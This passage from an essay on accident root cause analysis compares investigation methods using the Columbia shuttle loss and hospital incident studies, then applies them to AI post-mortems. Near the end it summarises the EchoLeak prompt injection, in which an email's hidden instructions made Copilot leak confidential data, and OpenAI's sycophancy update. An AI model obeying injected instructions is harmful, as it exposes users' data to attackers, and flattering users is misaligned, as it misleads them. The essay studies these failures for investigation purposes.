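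METR had argued in July that outside investigators should be able to run the models involved and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing only a finished model can't catch problems that arise earlier in development. Anthropic's summary of the agreement mentions neither training data nor earlier checkpoints, although "wide-ranging access" could include both. Without access to them, METR could rerun the incidents but would have to rely largely on Anthropic's account of the training.

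In late November, METR's list of updates included no report on the incidents. One may still exist, because the list also omits METR's August report on OpenAI. METR has published other work on Anthropic since September, but none of it replaces a report on the incidents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the company's own risk report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for that assessment, saying that it could help other developers move faster. For the same reason, Anthropic could withhold details of how it trained Mythos 5, and readers would then lack the evidence needed to check METR's conclusion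 about the cause.

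## How do aviation, medicine and engineering look for deeper causes?

Rerunning an incident or retraining a model can show why the model acted as it did. Investigators need other methods to find out why people released the model, restarted a test or dismissed a warning. Fields with a longer history of accidents have several such methods and often borrow them from each other. According to *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2016), medicine took root cause analysis from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the term covers a range of tools rather than a single technique.

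The five methods are easiest to compare when applied to the same accident. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 is a good choice because investigators documented its causes at every level, from the foam that struck the wing to decisions at the White House.

### What happened to Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a large piece of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank and hit the front edge of the left wing. Staff saw the strike on film the next day and made three requests over the following week for photographs of the wing in orbit, but NASA never obtained any. On 1 February, as Columbia re-entered the atmosphere, superheated air got in through a hole in the wing and melted its structure. The shuttle broke up and all seven astronauts died.

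NASA set up an independent investigation within two hours of losing contact with the space shuttle Columbia. The investigation's 13 board members and more than 120 staff worked for nearly seven months, with help from about 400 NASA engineers. Five lines of evidence, including sensor data and recovered debris, independently pointed to the foam. In tests on wing panels, foam caused damage ranging from cracks to a 16-by-17-inch hole.

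The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives NASA's organisation as much weight as the foam in explaining the accident. It criticises investigations that "identify the widget that broke or malfunctioned", find the person most closely connected with it, and stop there. Organisations then usually fix the part, retrain or replace the person, and wrongly believe the problem is solved.

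To support its organisational findings, the Board compared Columbia with Challenger, the shuttle that NASA lost in 1986. NASA had kept flying despite hot gas eroding rubber seals in the booster rockets before Challenger, and despite foam coming off the tank before Columbia. Both problems violated the design requirements, but each safe landing made them look more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. NASA's leaders had changed in the 17 years between the accidents, but the tight budgets, schedule pressure and weak safety office had persisted or returned. This is good evidence that replacing a few managers would not have been enough, although two accidents are a small sample.

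The Board also drew on two rival theories about dangerous technology. According to high reliability theory, a well-run organisation can prevent catastrophes, while in normal accident theory, complexity makes some accidents inevitable and extra safeguards can add to it. The Board found neither theory entirely suitable, but it used the first to describe the safety culture NASA needed and the second to warn against blindly trusting layers of safeguards.

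The investigators used fault trees, one of the five methods. They did not formally apply the other four, but their evidence is detailed enough to show what each would reveal.

### The five whys

The five whys, a favourite of software teams, became popular through the carmaker Toyota. Each question asks why the previous answer was true, so the method treats an accident as the end of a single chain. For Columbia, the chain might run like this:

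1. Why did Columbia break up? Hot air entered the left wing and melted its structure.
2. Why could the air get in? Foam had made a hole in the wing's front edge.
3. Why did foam hit the wing? It came off the fuel tank, as it had from the same spot on about a tenth of the flights with usable pictures.
4. Why was NASA still flying with this problem? Managers had come to see foam strikes as a maintenance issue.
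5. Why did they see them that way? Earlier shuttles had landed safely after being hit.

This chain goes well beyond the broken part. But "the wing was too weak" is also a good answer to the second question. It would lead to a design decision from the 1970s, because NASA had required the shuttle's heat protection to withstand only tiny impacts. A team that asked why nobody had tried to rescue the crew would arrive at the missing photographs. All three chains are accurate, but they lead to different fixes, and the method gives no reason to prefer one.

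*Root Cause Analysis* describes a simpler case with the same problem. Five questions trace badly stained tissue samples in a pathology laboratory to supplies that nobody had ordered on schedule. One answer is that poor washing may have contaminated the stains. The next question is why nobody had replaced the stains, so the chain never explains the poor washing.

Asking "why" five times is only a rule of thumb, so the stopping rule is loose. *Utilizing process mining in quality management*, a study from radiation oncology, stops asking when the answers go beyond what its team can change, such as the state of the national economy. This is practical, but as with NASA's similar rule, the result depends on who is asking.

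Card's *The problem with '5 whys'* (2016) named England's National Health Service among the many bodies promoting the method in healthcare. The service has since become more cautious. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) recommends the method for a "very superficial review" and calls it unsuitable as a key technique for investigating complex incidents. According to ECRI's *Should We Be Asking "Why Aren't We Questioning This Method?"* (2017), Card also objects that the method relies on "off-the-cuff deduction" instead of observation. The second answer in the Columbia chain illustrates the objection, because many people at NASA would have rejected it until they saw the impact tests.

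### Fault trees

Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised fault tree analysis in the early 1960s to study a missile's launch system. As in NASA's trees of suspected causes, the analyst puts the accident at the top and works down through every combination of events that could have produced it. Junctions called gates join the events. All the events below an AND gate must happen to produce the one above it, while any one event below an OR gate is enough.

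NASA drew fault trees for six parts of the shuttle and another for problems that involved several parts at once. Columbia could plausibly have broken up because damage made it uncontrollable or because it turned to an angle it could not survive. Flight data strongly suggested that the second explanation was wrong, so the investigators concentrated on damage. They closed a branch when data or recovered debris showed that the part in question had worked. The full analysis covered more than 3,000 elements, and the investigators could not rule out some of them. For instance, heavy rain had fallen before the launch. Tests showed that the foam did not tend to absorb water, but the Board could not entirely exclude an effect.

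Because they were so thorough, the investigators also found a separate danger in the shuttle's bolt catchers, which trap pieces of the large bolts that explosive charges break when the boosters separate. Every catcher they tested failed well below the expected load. The Board considered it unlikely that a catcher had damaged Columbia, but a five whys exercise that began with the hole in the wing would probably never have led anyone to test them.

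A fault tree can also give probabilities. At an AND gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the events if they are independent. At an OR gate, adding the probabilities gives a good approximation if they are small. In this simplified example, the 10% comes from the Board's count of foam losses, and the other starting figures are invented.

| Event | How it can happen | Chance |
|---|---|---|
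| Foam makes a hole in the wing | Foam comes off (10%) AND pierces the wing (1%) | 1 in 1,000 flights |
| Nobody discovers the hole | Engineers' calculations miss it (20%) AND photographs miss it (10%) | 1 in 50 holes |
| Foam destroys the shuttle | Foam makes a hole AND nobody discovers it | 1 in 50,000 flights |
| Debris of any kind destroys the shuttle | Foam does (1 in 50,000) OR other debris does (1 in 25,000) | About 1 in 17,000 flights |

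The example optimistically assumes that NASA could save the crew whenever somebody found a hole. This is not absurd, because NASA later estimated that Columbia's crew could have stayed in orbit until 15 February and that a second shuttle, Atlantis, could have launched to fetch them as early as 10 February.

The second row of the table contains a more serious mistake, because the two checks were not independent. Managers already believed that foam was harmless, so they turned down the photographs before the calculations were finished. Without photographs, a hole goes undiscovered whenever the calculations miss it, so the chance of missing a hole is 20% instead of 2%. This makes the foam route ten times as likely, at 1 in 5,000 flights. An analyst can add the managers' belief to the tree, but only after thinking of it, and its probability would be hard to estimate.

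The numbers can still help in deciding what to protect. In a 1990 study, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck estimated the chance of losing a shuttle to failed heat-resistant tiles at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. They attributed roughly 85% of that risk to 15% of the tiled area. NASA praised the work, but the Board concluded that the agency had not made full use of it.

An analyst stops extending a branch at events that are simple enough to check against evidence, or for which failure rates exist. This suits hardware better than management, because a valve either stuck or didn't, while a safety office weakens gradually.

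### Reason's latent failures and HFACS

The British psychologist James Reason distinguished two kinds of failure. Active failures are the mistakes and rule-breaking of people working directly with a system. Latent failures, which Reason later called latent conditions, are weaknesses introduced by designers and managers, sometimes years before an accident. In the familiar picture of this model, each defence is a slice of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* describes how the more thorough investigations in healthcare establish a timeline, identify the active failures, and then look for the latent conditions behind them.

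Several of Columbia's defences had holes. The design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris, but debris had damaged more than 300 tiles on the shuttle's first flight in 1981. Reviewers should have caught unresolved dangers before each launch, yet they repeatedly accepted the foam loss. Engineers assessed the damage during the flight with a tool not designed for such a large impact. Safety staff attended the meetings but mostly kept quiet.

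Looking for latent conditions makes it harder to end an investigation by blaming someone. Reason (1997) observed that responding to accidents with "blame and train" may do nothing to prevent the next one, but it relieves anxiety because the organisation appears to be doing something.

Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann turned the model into the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), a checklist for investigating crashes in American naval aviation. HFACS has four levels, each with standard categories. An investigator starts with the unsafe act and works upwards. The Columbia investigators later consulted Wiegmann, among other experts.

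| HFACS level | What it covers | Example from Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors and violations by the people directly involved | Engineers discounted a prediction of deep damage, and a manager stopped an attempt to get photographs |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The state of those people and their working conditions | The analysts had never before had sole responsibility for the damage tool, and some engineers feared ridicule if they spoke up |
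| Unsafe supervision | Poor oversight, or known problems that supervisors leave uncorrected | The mission's managers met five times in 16 days, though their rules called for daily meetings |
| Organisational influences | Resources, climate and procedures | Cuts had shrunk the safety staff, and the shuttle programme they were checking paid for much of their work |

Standard categories let investigators compare hundreds of crashes and see, for example, whether poor supervision is becoming more common. They fit Columbia less well, because HFACS starts from the person at the controls and the astronauts made no mistake that contributed to the accident. The investigator must decide whose acts belong on the bottom level. The managers' refusal of the photographs is an unsafe act if they count as operators, but a failure of supervision if they count as supervisors.

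The original version also covers no causes above the organisation, so it leaves out Congress and the White House. Classifying a decision as "inadequate supervision" doesn't explain why a supervisor made it.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, call the Swiss cheese model an older view that assumes failures are random. Reason's emphasis on management suggests a more complicated view, though the picture of holes lining up makes an accident look like bad luck. But at NASA, the same pressure to save money and time had weakened several of the defences together.

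### Rasmussen's AcciMap

Jens Rasmussen, who had written about investigators' stopping rules, thought that people at every level of a system adapt to pressure to save money and effort. Each adaptation may be reasonable where it happens, but together they can move the whole system towards an accident. In the 1990s he developed AcciMap to show how this pressure passes between levels. An AcciMap is a diagram with a row for each level. The investigator places decisions and events in their rows, then draws arrows from each one to whatever it influenced.

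From the bottom up, a much-reduced AcciMap of Columbia would contain:

- Equipment and surroundings: a foam ramp on the tank that sometimes broke off, and a wing panel in its path.
- Physical events and people's actions: the strike itself, and the engineers' attempt to assess it without photographs.
- Technical and operational management: after a large piece of foam came off in October 2002, shuttle managers set a deadline for finding the cause, then moved it until after Columbia's flight.
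- Company management: NASA headquarters set a target of 19 February 2004 for launching a section of the International Space Station called Node 2.
- Regulators and associations: the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reviewed NASA's plans, but it could only advise.
- Government: the White House and Congress had put the over-budget station on probation, and NASA feared losing their support if it missed its targets.

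The most revealing arrows run from the station's schedule down to the foam. Meeting the target required ten flights in less than 16 months, and NASA headquarters sent out a screensaver that counted down the seconds. When the Board asked about undue pressure, various senior managers denied it, but many employees said they had felt it and worried about safety. The Board sided with the employees. It had charts showing how managers were recovering lost days, and more than half of the slides in the monthly briefings for NASA's head were typically about the days left in the schedule.

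This evidence connects a political demand to a deadline, and the deadline to work that NASA postponed. It explains less about why managers refused the photographs. They considered how the foam strike might affect the launch schedule, but they also sincerely believed that foam was harmless, and they might have refused the photographs even if the deadline had been a year later.

The top row provides a natural stopping point, although an investigator could add voters or the world economy above it. AcciMap's main weakness is that arrows are so easy to draw. An arrow for an effect that tests have confirmed looks the same as one for an influence that merely seems plausible. Two investigators may draw different maps of the same accident, and the lack of standard categories makes accidents harder to compare than with HFACS. An AcciMap also shows what people decided but doesn't necessarily explain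 how the situation looked to them.

### Leveson's STAMP and CAST

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who also advised the Columbia investigators, treats safety as a control problem in her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). A controller can be a thermostat, a pilot, a manager or a regulator. Each controller acts on a model of what it controls, and feedback should keep that model accurate. An accident happens when the controllers together fail to keep the system within safe limits, often because one of them acts sensibly on an inaccurate model.

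Kroll and colleagues use Leveson's work to argue that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. Columbia's wing is a partial example. Its panels were much tougher in tests than the specification required, yet the foam still broke one. The specification was low because the designers expected only tiny pieces of debris to hit the shuttle, and a separate requirement prohibited the tank from shedding any. Once NASA accepted foam losses, the wing's specification no longer made sense. The tank and the wing belonged to different offices, and the office meant to coordinate them did not have continuous responsibility for the foam.

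Leveson's procedure for investigating accidents, called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), has five parts:

1. Establish the loss, the hazard that led to it and the events, without assigning blame.
2. Draw the controllers, the instructions they give and the feedback they receive.
3. For each controller, find out what it should have done, what it did, and why that seemed right at the time.
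4. Look for problems that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication or gradual changes in priorities.
5. Recommend changes, and arrange for someone to check that they work.

The third part gives the fullest explanation of the missing photographs. The managers had recently attended a review that accepted foam as safe. A tile expert they trusted told them early in the flight that any damage would be a maintenance matter. They asked whether anyone had a "mandatory requirement" for pictures, and no such requirement reached them. The engineers had sent their request through their own department, outside the mission's chain of command, so it looked to the managers like a technical wish, not an urgent need. The managers also assumed nothing could be done about serious damage even if they found it.

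The engineers also wrongly believed that the refusal was a final answer to their request, when it was partly a response to an earlier request from a different group. They then had to convince managers that the shuttle was unsafe, without having the pictures that might have proved it.

The CAST explanation suggests improving feedback rather than replacing the managers, which would have been the obvious fix if investigators had simply concluded that they were careless. The Board recommended making it a standard requirement to photograph every shuttle in orbit, so that engineers would not have to persuade anyone to take the pictures.

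CAST's question about what seemed right at the time also protects against hindsight bias. During the Challenger investigation, the physicist Richard Feynman compared launching shuttles with known faults to Russian roulette. The Board replied that this description was possible only in hindsight, because a roulette player knows death may be imminent, whereas NASA's staff did not see their decisions that way. The Board still held individuals responsible for their actions. A decision can be understandable and still be bad, and these managers could have asked more questions.

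Leveson doesn't think an investigation should look for a root cause, so CAST has no natural stopping point. In practice, investigators choose which controllers to include and stop when they can explain the behaviour of each one. The method tends to produce many findings without showing which mattered most. It also depends on honest interviews and internal messages, which an outsider may not get. It can't replace the physical investigation, because interviews couldn't have shown that foam could break the wing.

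### Comparing the five methods

| Method | Cause of an accident | Where it stops | What it shows about Columbia | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five whys | One chain of events | After about five answers, or at something the team can fix | Safe landings made foam seem harmless | Other chains |
| Fault tree | Combinations of events | At events that analysts can check or count | Foam, and not faulty steering, led to the breakup | Gradual changes, and shared causes that nobody adds |
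| Latent failures and HFACS | Weaknesses in several defences | At the organisation | Safety checks failed at every level | Why people made their decisions, and pressure from government |
| AcciMap | Adaptation to pressure across society | At government | The station's schedule delayed work on the foam | How strong the evidence is for each arrow |
| STAMP and CAST | Inadequate control, often based on false beliefs | When every included controller's behaviour makes sense | Managers and engineers misunderstood each other | Which cause mattered most |

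Combining methods makes more sense than choosing one. A fault tree works well for establishing what broke, and investigators can then use CAST to explain the decisions around it. An AcciMap helps when the evidence points to causes outside the organisation. The five whys may be enough for a small problem that a team can fix and then monitor. The evidence on whether these methods prevent accidents is thinner than their popularity suggests.

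### How a standing safety board works

The methods don't determine who investigates or when the findings become public. NASA assembled the Columbia board after the accident, whereas the United States has a permanent investigator for civil aviation and other transport, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is independent of the regulators and can't fine or prosecute anyone. Its procedure separates three tasks that a company's post-mortem usually combines.

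After a major crash, the NTSB begins by sending specialists in subjects such as engines, weather and flight operations to the site to collect facts in separate groups. The airline, the manufacturer and the unions can lend technical experts to these groups, but not lawyers or insurers. The groups write factual reports without conclusions about the cause, and the NTSB publishes them in a public file, usually before it has decided on the cause. Readers who disagree with its conclusion can check the same evidence.

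The NTSB's own staff then analyse the facts. The companies may submit proposed conclusions but don't help to draft the official ones. For major accidents, the agency's board, which has up to five members appointed by the president, votes in public on the findings and on a statement of probable cause. The statement often also lists contributing factors, such as poor oversight by a regulator. At the NTSB, "probable cause" means the official verdict, whereas NASA uses the term for a cause that the evidence favours.

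The third task is to make recommendations. The NTSB addresses each one to an organisation that could act on it, and can issue urgent ones long before it has determined the cause. Recipients don't have to follow them, but the transport secretary must respond within 90 days to those sent to the department, and the NTSB keeps a public record of whether recipients have acted.

The system has weaknesses. The people who know an aircraft best often work for its manufacturer, so the NTSB depends on experts whose employer may be at fault. A short statement of probable cause can also draw attention away from the longer list of findings behind it.

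The Columbia investigators also separated facts from judgements, with one chapter that records the flight and contains no findings. They took some testimony off the record so that employees would speak frankly. But the changes they wanted NASA to make before flying again mostly addressed the physical cause, such as preventing foam loss and inspecting the shuttle in orbit. Most of the organisational changes were for the longer term. It was reasonable to deal with the foam first, but the Board, unlike a permanent one, could not keep checking what became of its recommendations. The deeper changes therefore depended on an agency that, in the Board's words, had a history of "ignoring external recommendations, or making improvements that atrophy with time".

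## Does root cause analysis work, and do accidents have root causes?

Few accidents get an investigation as thorough as Columbia's. Hospitals offer better evidence of what routine investigations achieve, because they carry out so many. Since 1997, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required a root cause analysis after the most serious incidents. *Effective interventions and implementation strategies to reduce adverse drug events* (Mills, Neily and colleagues, 2008) reports that hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) submitted 1,083 analyses of single incidents in the 2004 financial year. Most research on these investigations counts what the investigators recommended, and much less measures whether patients became safer.

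### What hospitals change after an incident

Peerally and colleagues describe a hospital where a patient received the wrong lens in a routine cataract operation. The investigators found that two lenses had been in the room and that the double check had failed. They recommended a protocol stressing the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens, a training programme, better documentation and a poster about double checks. A year later another patient at the same hospital received the wrong lens, and this time the surgeon had chosen it.

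All four measures relied mainly on people being more careful. Safety researchers call such measures weak, using a scale developed by the VA. Training, warnings and new policies are weak, while checklists, software changes and extra staff are medium. Strong actions change equipment, buildings or processes so that safety depends less on anyone's attention. One example is changing an electronic record so that only a sufficiently senior doctor can alter the criteria for an emergency call.

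*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) studied 302 analyses that one large teaching hospital in New York State completed between 2001 and 2008. Only 106 proposed solutions. Of the 499 solutions proposed, 20% were training, 20% were changes to a process, 15% were reminders of existing policy, and 5% were changes to the physical environment. After one surgical team left a sponge inside a patient, the investigators decided the hospital's counting policy was "effective as written" and proposed re-emphasising it at staff meetings.

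Other researchers have applied the VA's scale to larger samples. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) covered every root cause analysis of the most serious incidents in one Australian state over about five years. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) sampled more recent investigations from three states. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) combined 11 earlier studies from six countries.

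| Study | Recommendations | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbert and colleagues | 1,137, from 227 investigations (2010 to 2015) | 8% | 44% | 48% |
| Bowditch and colleagues | 1,006, from 300 investigations (2022 and 2023) | 6% | 51% | 43% |
| Lea and colleagues | 3,262 that fitted the scale | 7% | 28% | 65% |

The results are similar, but they aren't fully independent. Hibbert worked on both Australian studies, and more than a third of the recommendations that Lea and colleagues collected came from Hibbert's and Kellogg's papers. Counting recommendations may also be a little unfair, since one strong action can be enough. But 72% of the investigations in the earlier Australian study and 80% in the later one had no strong recommendations.

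Rating a corrective action "weak" is also a prediction about how well it will work, not a measurement. Lea and colleagues found that scales like the VA's came largely from other industries and that hospitals use them with little evidence from hospitals. Some evidence comes from Mills and colleagues, who reviewed 993 corrective actions that VA hospitals had proposed after medication errors and asked safety managers how well each had worked. Managers tended to report better outcomes after changes to equipment or bedside care, and were less likely to call the outcome "much better" after training. However, the correlations were only about 0.1, and the managers were rating their own hospitals' work. Hospitals may also choose training for problems that are hard to solve otherwise.

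### Are patients safer?

Kellogg and colleagues knew of no trial that had tested root cause analysis. At the hospital they studied, staff left objects inside patients 25 times in eight years, though each case led to a new analysis. The researchers blame the quality of the proposed solutions. They may be right, but the hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so this happened in roughly one operation in 11,000. With so few cases, we can't tell from the recurrences alone whether the analyses achieved nothing or halved the number of cases.

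Two reviews of the wider evidence had different results. *How much of root cause analysis translates into improved patient safety* (Martín-Delgado, Martínez-García and colleagues, 2020) found 21 relevant studies, only two of which showed to some extent that patients had become safer. It concluded that root cause analysis is useful for identifying causes but not for putting effective measures in place. *Does root cause analysis improve patient safety?* (Shah, Falconer and Cimiotti, 2022) looked only at VA hospitals, and all ten of its studies reported improvements.

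The VA may be better at root cause analysis. Each of its hospitals has a full-time patient safety manager, and the hospital's director signs every analysis. But all ten studies looked back at past changes, and such comparisons can make a useless fix look effective. Suppose a hospital averages one operation on the wrong body part a year, then has three in a year and investigates. If these errors happen independently and at a constant rate, the hospital has a 92% chance of having fewer than three the following year even if it changes nothing.

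A better method of investigation may not be enough to produce stronger fixes. England's National Health Service recently replaced root cause analysis with an approach that looks at how staff, tasks, equipment and organisation interact. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compares seven reports from before the change with seven from after it, all from one mental health organisation. The later reports scored higher for taking a systems approach and for involving patients and families, but 89% of their recommendations were in the weakest category, which includes training and policy updates, compared with 82% before. The sample is too small to show that the new approach did worse, and the later reports covered only deaths, while the earlier ones covered a wider range of incidents.

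Peerally and colleagues suggest several reasons why hospitals settle for weak fixes. Local staff usually investigate, often without specialist training, and must finish within 60 days in the UK or 45 in the United States. They may stop at "a cause of mutual convenience" that leaves out anything their organisation can't change. For instance, a hospital can't redesign a supplier's equipment, so it writes a new protocol instead. Hospitals then carry out only 45 to 70% of the actions they plan.

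Hospital investigations therefore have a disappointing record, but the incidents may still have had deeper causes. A team can identify a cause correctly and then choose a poor fix. *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), a paper on accident investigators, starts from earlier evidence that cognitive and political biases affect which remedies investigators choose.

### The case against a single root cause

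Richard Cook, an American anaesthetist who studied accidents, argued that complex systems have so many defences that several failures must combine before anyone gets hurt. Each failure is necessary, and they are sufficient only in combination. Nothing in the events makes one failure the root, so choosing one is a social decision, which may depend on who should take responsibility or what the organisation is able to change. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, similarly holds that investigators construct causes after the event rather than discover them.

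The first wrong-lens operation happened only because there was a second lens in the room and a check failed. Given the same facts, a hospital will probably retrain its staff if it calls the failed check the root cause, but it may change what staff can bring into the room if it chooses the second lens.

The method of investigation also influences which causes investigators choose. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*. Each manual's assumptions about how accidents happen determine which causes an investigator looks for and therefore finds. Those causes then become the list of things to fix.

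The recent Australian investigations fit this idea. In almost all the reports, investigators claimed to take a systems approach, but 47% of the contributing factors concerned the people involved, and only 2% concerned anything outside the health service, such as government budgets. Investigators relied mostly on interviews and documents, where individual mistakes are easy to see. Half of the investigations named no more than two contributing factors. Bowditch and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where specialists in how people interact with technology often find 15 or 16. Aviation incidents may really have more causes, but we would also expect this gap if training affects what investigators notice.

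Rasmussen's work on stopping rules helps explain why so many investigations end with retraining. People tend to stop looking for causes when they find a familiar one that seems a reasonable explanation, particularly if they know a remedy. Everyone has forgotten to check something, and any hospital can organise a training session, so an investigator who finds a forgotten check has little reason to continue. *A method to identify investigative blind spots (MIBS)* (Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson, 2022) identifies the pressure investigators work under as one source of the issues they systematically miss.

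An article published by IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, goes further and argues that causal reasoning is not sufficient for understanding accidents in modern process plants. Even if that is right, investigators still need causal reasoning, because anyone who recommends a fix is claiming that it would make accidents less likely, which is a claim about causes.

### Ranking causes without choosing one root

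Leveson's method shows that investigators can look for systemic problems without searching for a single root cause. Many hospital teams don't limit themselves to one cause either. Kwok, Mah and Pang counted 504 root causes in 214 reports from Hong Kong, or about 2.4 per report. According to the American medical primer *Root Cause Analysis*, some people would rename the method "systems analysis", which would avoid suggesting a single root.

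Cook's argument shows that every condition was necessary for the accident that happened, but the conditions may not be equally important for preventing the next one. Investigators can rank causes by how many future failures removing each one would prevent. In an invented example, a hospital that changes nothing will have 20 mix-ups over the next ten years, involving lenses, blood and artificial hips.

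| Cause | Future mix-ups that depend on it | Fix | Share of those the fix prevents | Mix-ups prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One surgeon misreads labels | 1 | Retrain the surgeon | 50% | 0.5 |
| Spare lenses in the operating room | 4 | Allow only one lens in the room | 90% | 3.6 |
| Staff double-check out of habit, without really looking | 20 | Redesign the check | 30% | 6 |

Redesigning the check looks best, but the rule about lenses would do more good if the redesign prevented only 15% of mix-ups, which is 3. The most widespread cause is therefore not always the best one to tackle first. The hospital could also make both changes.

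These numbers are hard to estimate from a single accident. Peerally and colleagues recommend analysing many incidents together, which shows how often the same cause appears. The VA already does this for medication errors. In one quarter, its hospitals produced 111 combined reviews covering 4,834 incidents. Knowing that a problem is common evidently doesn't guarantee a strong fix, since about half of the resulting actions were training or policy changes and only 11% improved equipment or computers.

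The objection from Cook and Hollnagel is therefore a good argument against naming only one root cause, but not against looking for several.

### Hindsight and explanations that always fit

Hindsight bias makes causes look more obvious than they were. Suppose nurses note a vague worry about 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients, and the only five patients who later become dangerously ill are among those 100. An investigator who reads only those five files will find an ignored warning in every one. But when the nurses wrote their notes, each patient they worried about had only a 5% chance of becoming dangerously ill. The worries may still have been worth acting on if a further test was cheap, but failing to do so is a much milder criticism than ignoring an obvious danger.

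Reading the other 95 files would correct the mistake, but hospitals rarely investigate when nothing goes wrong. Kellogg and colleagues want them to study near misses too, since these often contain useful warnings.

Challinor and colleagues graded reports using a checklist that gives credit for avoiding counterfactual reasoning. This seems to conflict with NASA's test, which is whether a failure would have happened without a suspected cause. The checklist is presumably aimed at statements such as "the nurse should have called a doctor". A call might have saved the patient, but the statement doesn't explain why the nurse didn't make one.

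Investigators who avoid blaming nurses or pilots can make a different mistake by blaming "organisational pressure" for everything. They can say that managers pushed staff who rushed or let slow staff become complacent, and that the pressure was unspoken if no document mentions a deadline. No finding could count against such an explanation, so we learn nothing from it about the particular accident. It can also be a way of blaming managers without asking why their decisions made sense to them.

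Comparison with uneventful cases helps here too. Suppose a ward was short of staff on 80% of the days when something went wrong. If it was also short of staff on 80% of its other days, the shortage doesn't explain why things went wrong on some days and not others. If it was short of staff on only 40% of its other days, the shortage would be worth investigating further.

### What a claim about a deeper cause should show

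Suppose an investigator believes that understaffing led a surgical team to leave a sponge inside a patient. A defensible version of that claim needs four kinds of evidence:

- The condition existed beforehand. Rotas from the time should confirm that the team was short of people, because staff may remember the day as busier than it was.
- It affected this operation. For example, the nurse who normally does the second count was covering another room.
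- It made the failure more likely. Short-staffed teams should miss more counts than full ones, and if they don't, the investigator should drop or weaken the claim.
- It would cause similar failures if left in place. The investigator should say which ones, such as missed checks on blood or medicines, so that others can look for them.

Investigators often have only some of this evidence, particularly after a rare accident. They can still call the cause probable, as NASA does, and say which evidence is missing.

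The effect of the fix is further evidence, but somebody has to collect it after the investigation ends. In the VA study, only 560 of the 993 actions were aimed at a root cause, fully carried out and measured for their effect. None of the 11 studies that Lea and colleagues reviewed gave full figures on whether incidents recurred. Investigators could make the effect easier to check by writing down in advance which figure should change if they are right, and by when.

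## What would these methods change in an AI post-mortem?

Researchers have started adapting accident analysis methods to AI, mostly by giving investigators categories of cause to check and lists of records to request. Applying one complete method to one failure helps show what a post-mortem would gain. OpenAI's sycophancy update of April 2025 is a suitable case because the company and reporters have together described most of the people involved.

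### Three groups of causes

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the causes of agent failures into three groups, in the tradition of checklists such as HFACS:

- System factors come from development. They include training data and feedback, the learning method, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the software that connects a model to its tools.
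- Contextual factors belong to a particular use, such as an unclear task, excessive access to tools or a web page containing hidden instructions.
- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the agent does. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly, or carry out a sensible choice badly. The label doesn't imply that agents think like people.

Their worked example is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The scaffolding failed to filter the email (a system factor), and Copilot could read an inbox that an attacker could write to (a contextual factor). The cognitive error is uncertain: Copilot may have mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's, or recognised them as foreign and obeyed anyway. Clearer labels on outside text might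 help if Copilot confused the two, but would do little if it knowingly obeyed the attacker. To find out which happened, investigators would need Copilot's logs and reasoning, which the public advisories left out.

The framework therefore matches causes to the records that would test them. Activity logs contain the prompts, outside material, reasoning and actions. System documentation identifies the version and lists changes to its training data, feedback and software. Tool records cover permissions and errors. A log of training changes helps only with system factors, while an agent's written reasoning can help with all three groups of causes. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, and longer if the agent's work is risky. They mention that Anthropic kept conversations for 30 days by default, which could be too short for harm that builds up over months.

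Ezell and colleagues cite the sycophancy update as an example of a system factor. That covers the training incentive, but none of their three groups of factors covers the decision to launch, and their list of records doesn't include testers' objections or the reasons for approving a release.

### Causes drawn from incident reports

Working from existing reports takes less work. *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents* (Mylius, 2024) used language models to read incident reports and infer possible causes, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes as a form of fault-tree analysis. Applied to hundreds of reports, this method could reveal recurring causes. But Columbia's fault trees were strong because investigators could close a branch when the debris ruled it out. Public incident databases rely heavily on news articles, which rarely contain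 the evidence to do this, so a language model can fill a tree with causes that are merely plausible.

Sorting incidents into categories is easier, and researchers are still checking how well language models do it. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with expert reviewers.

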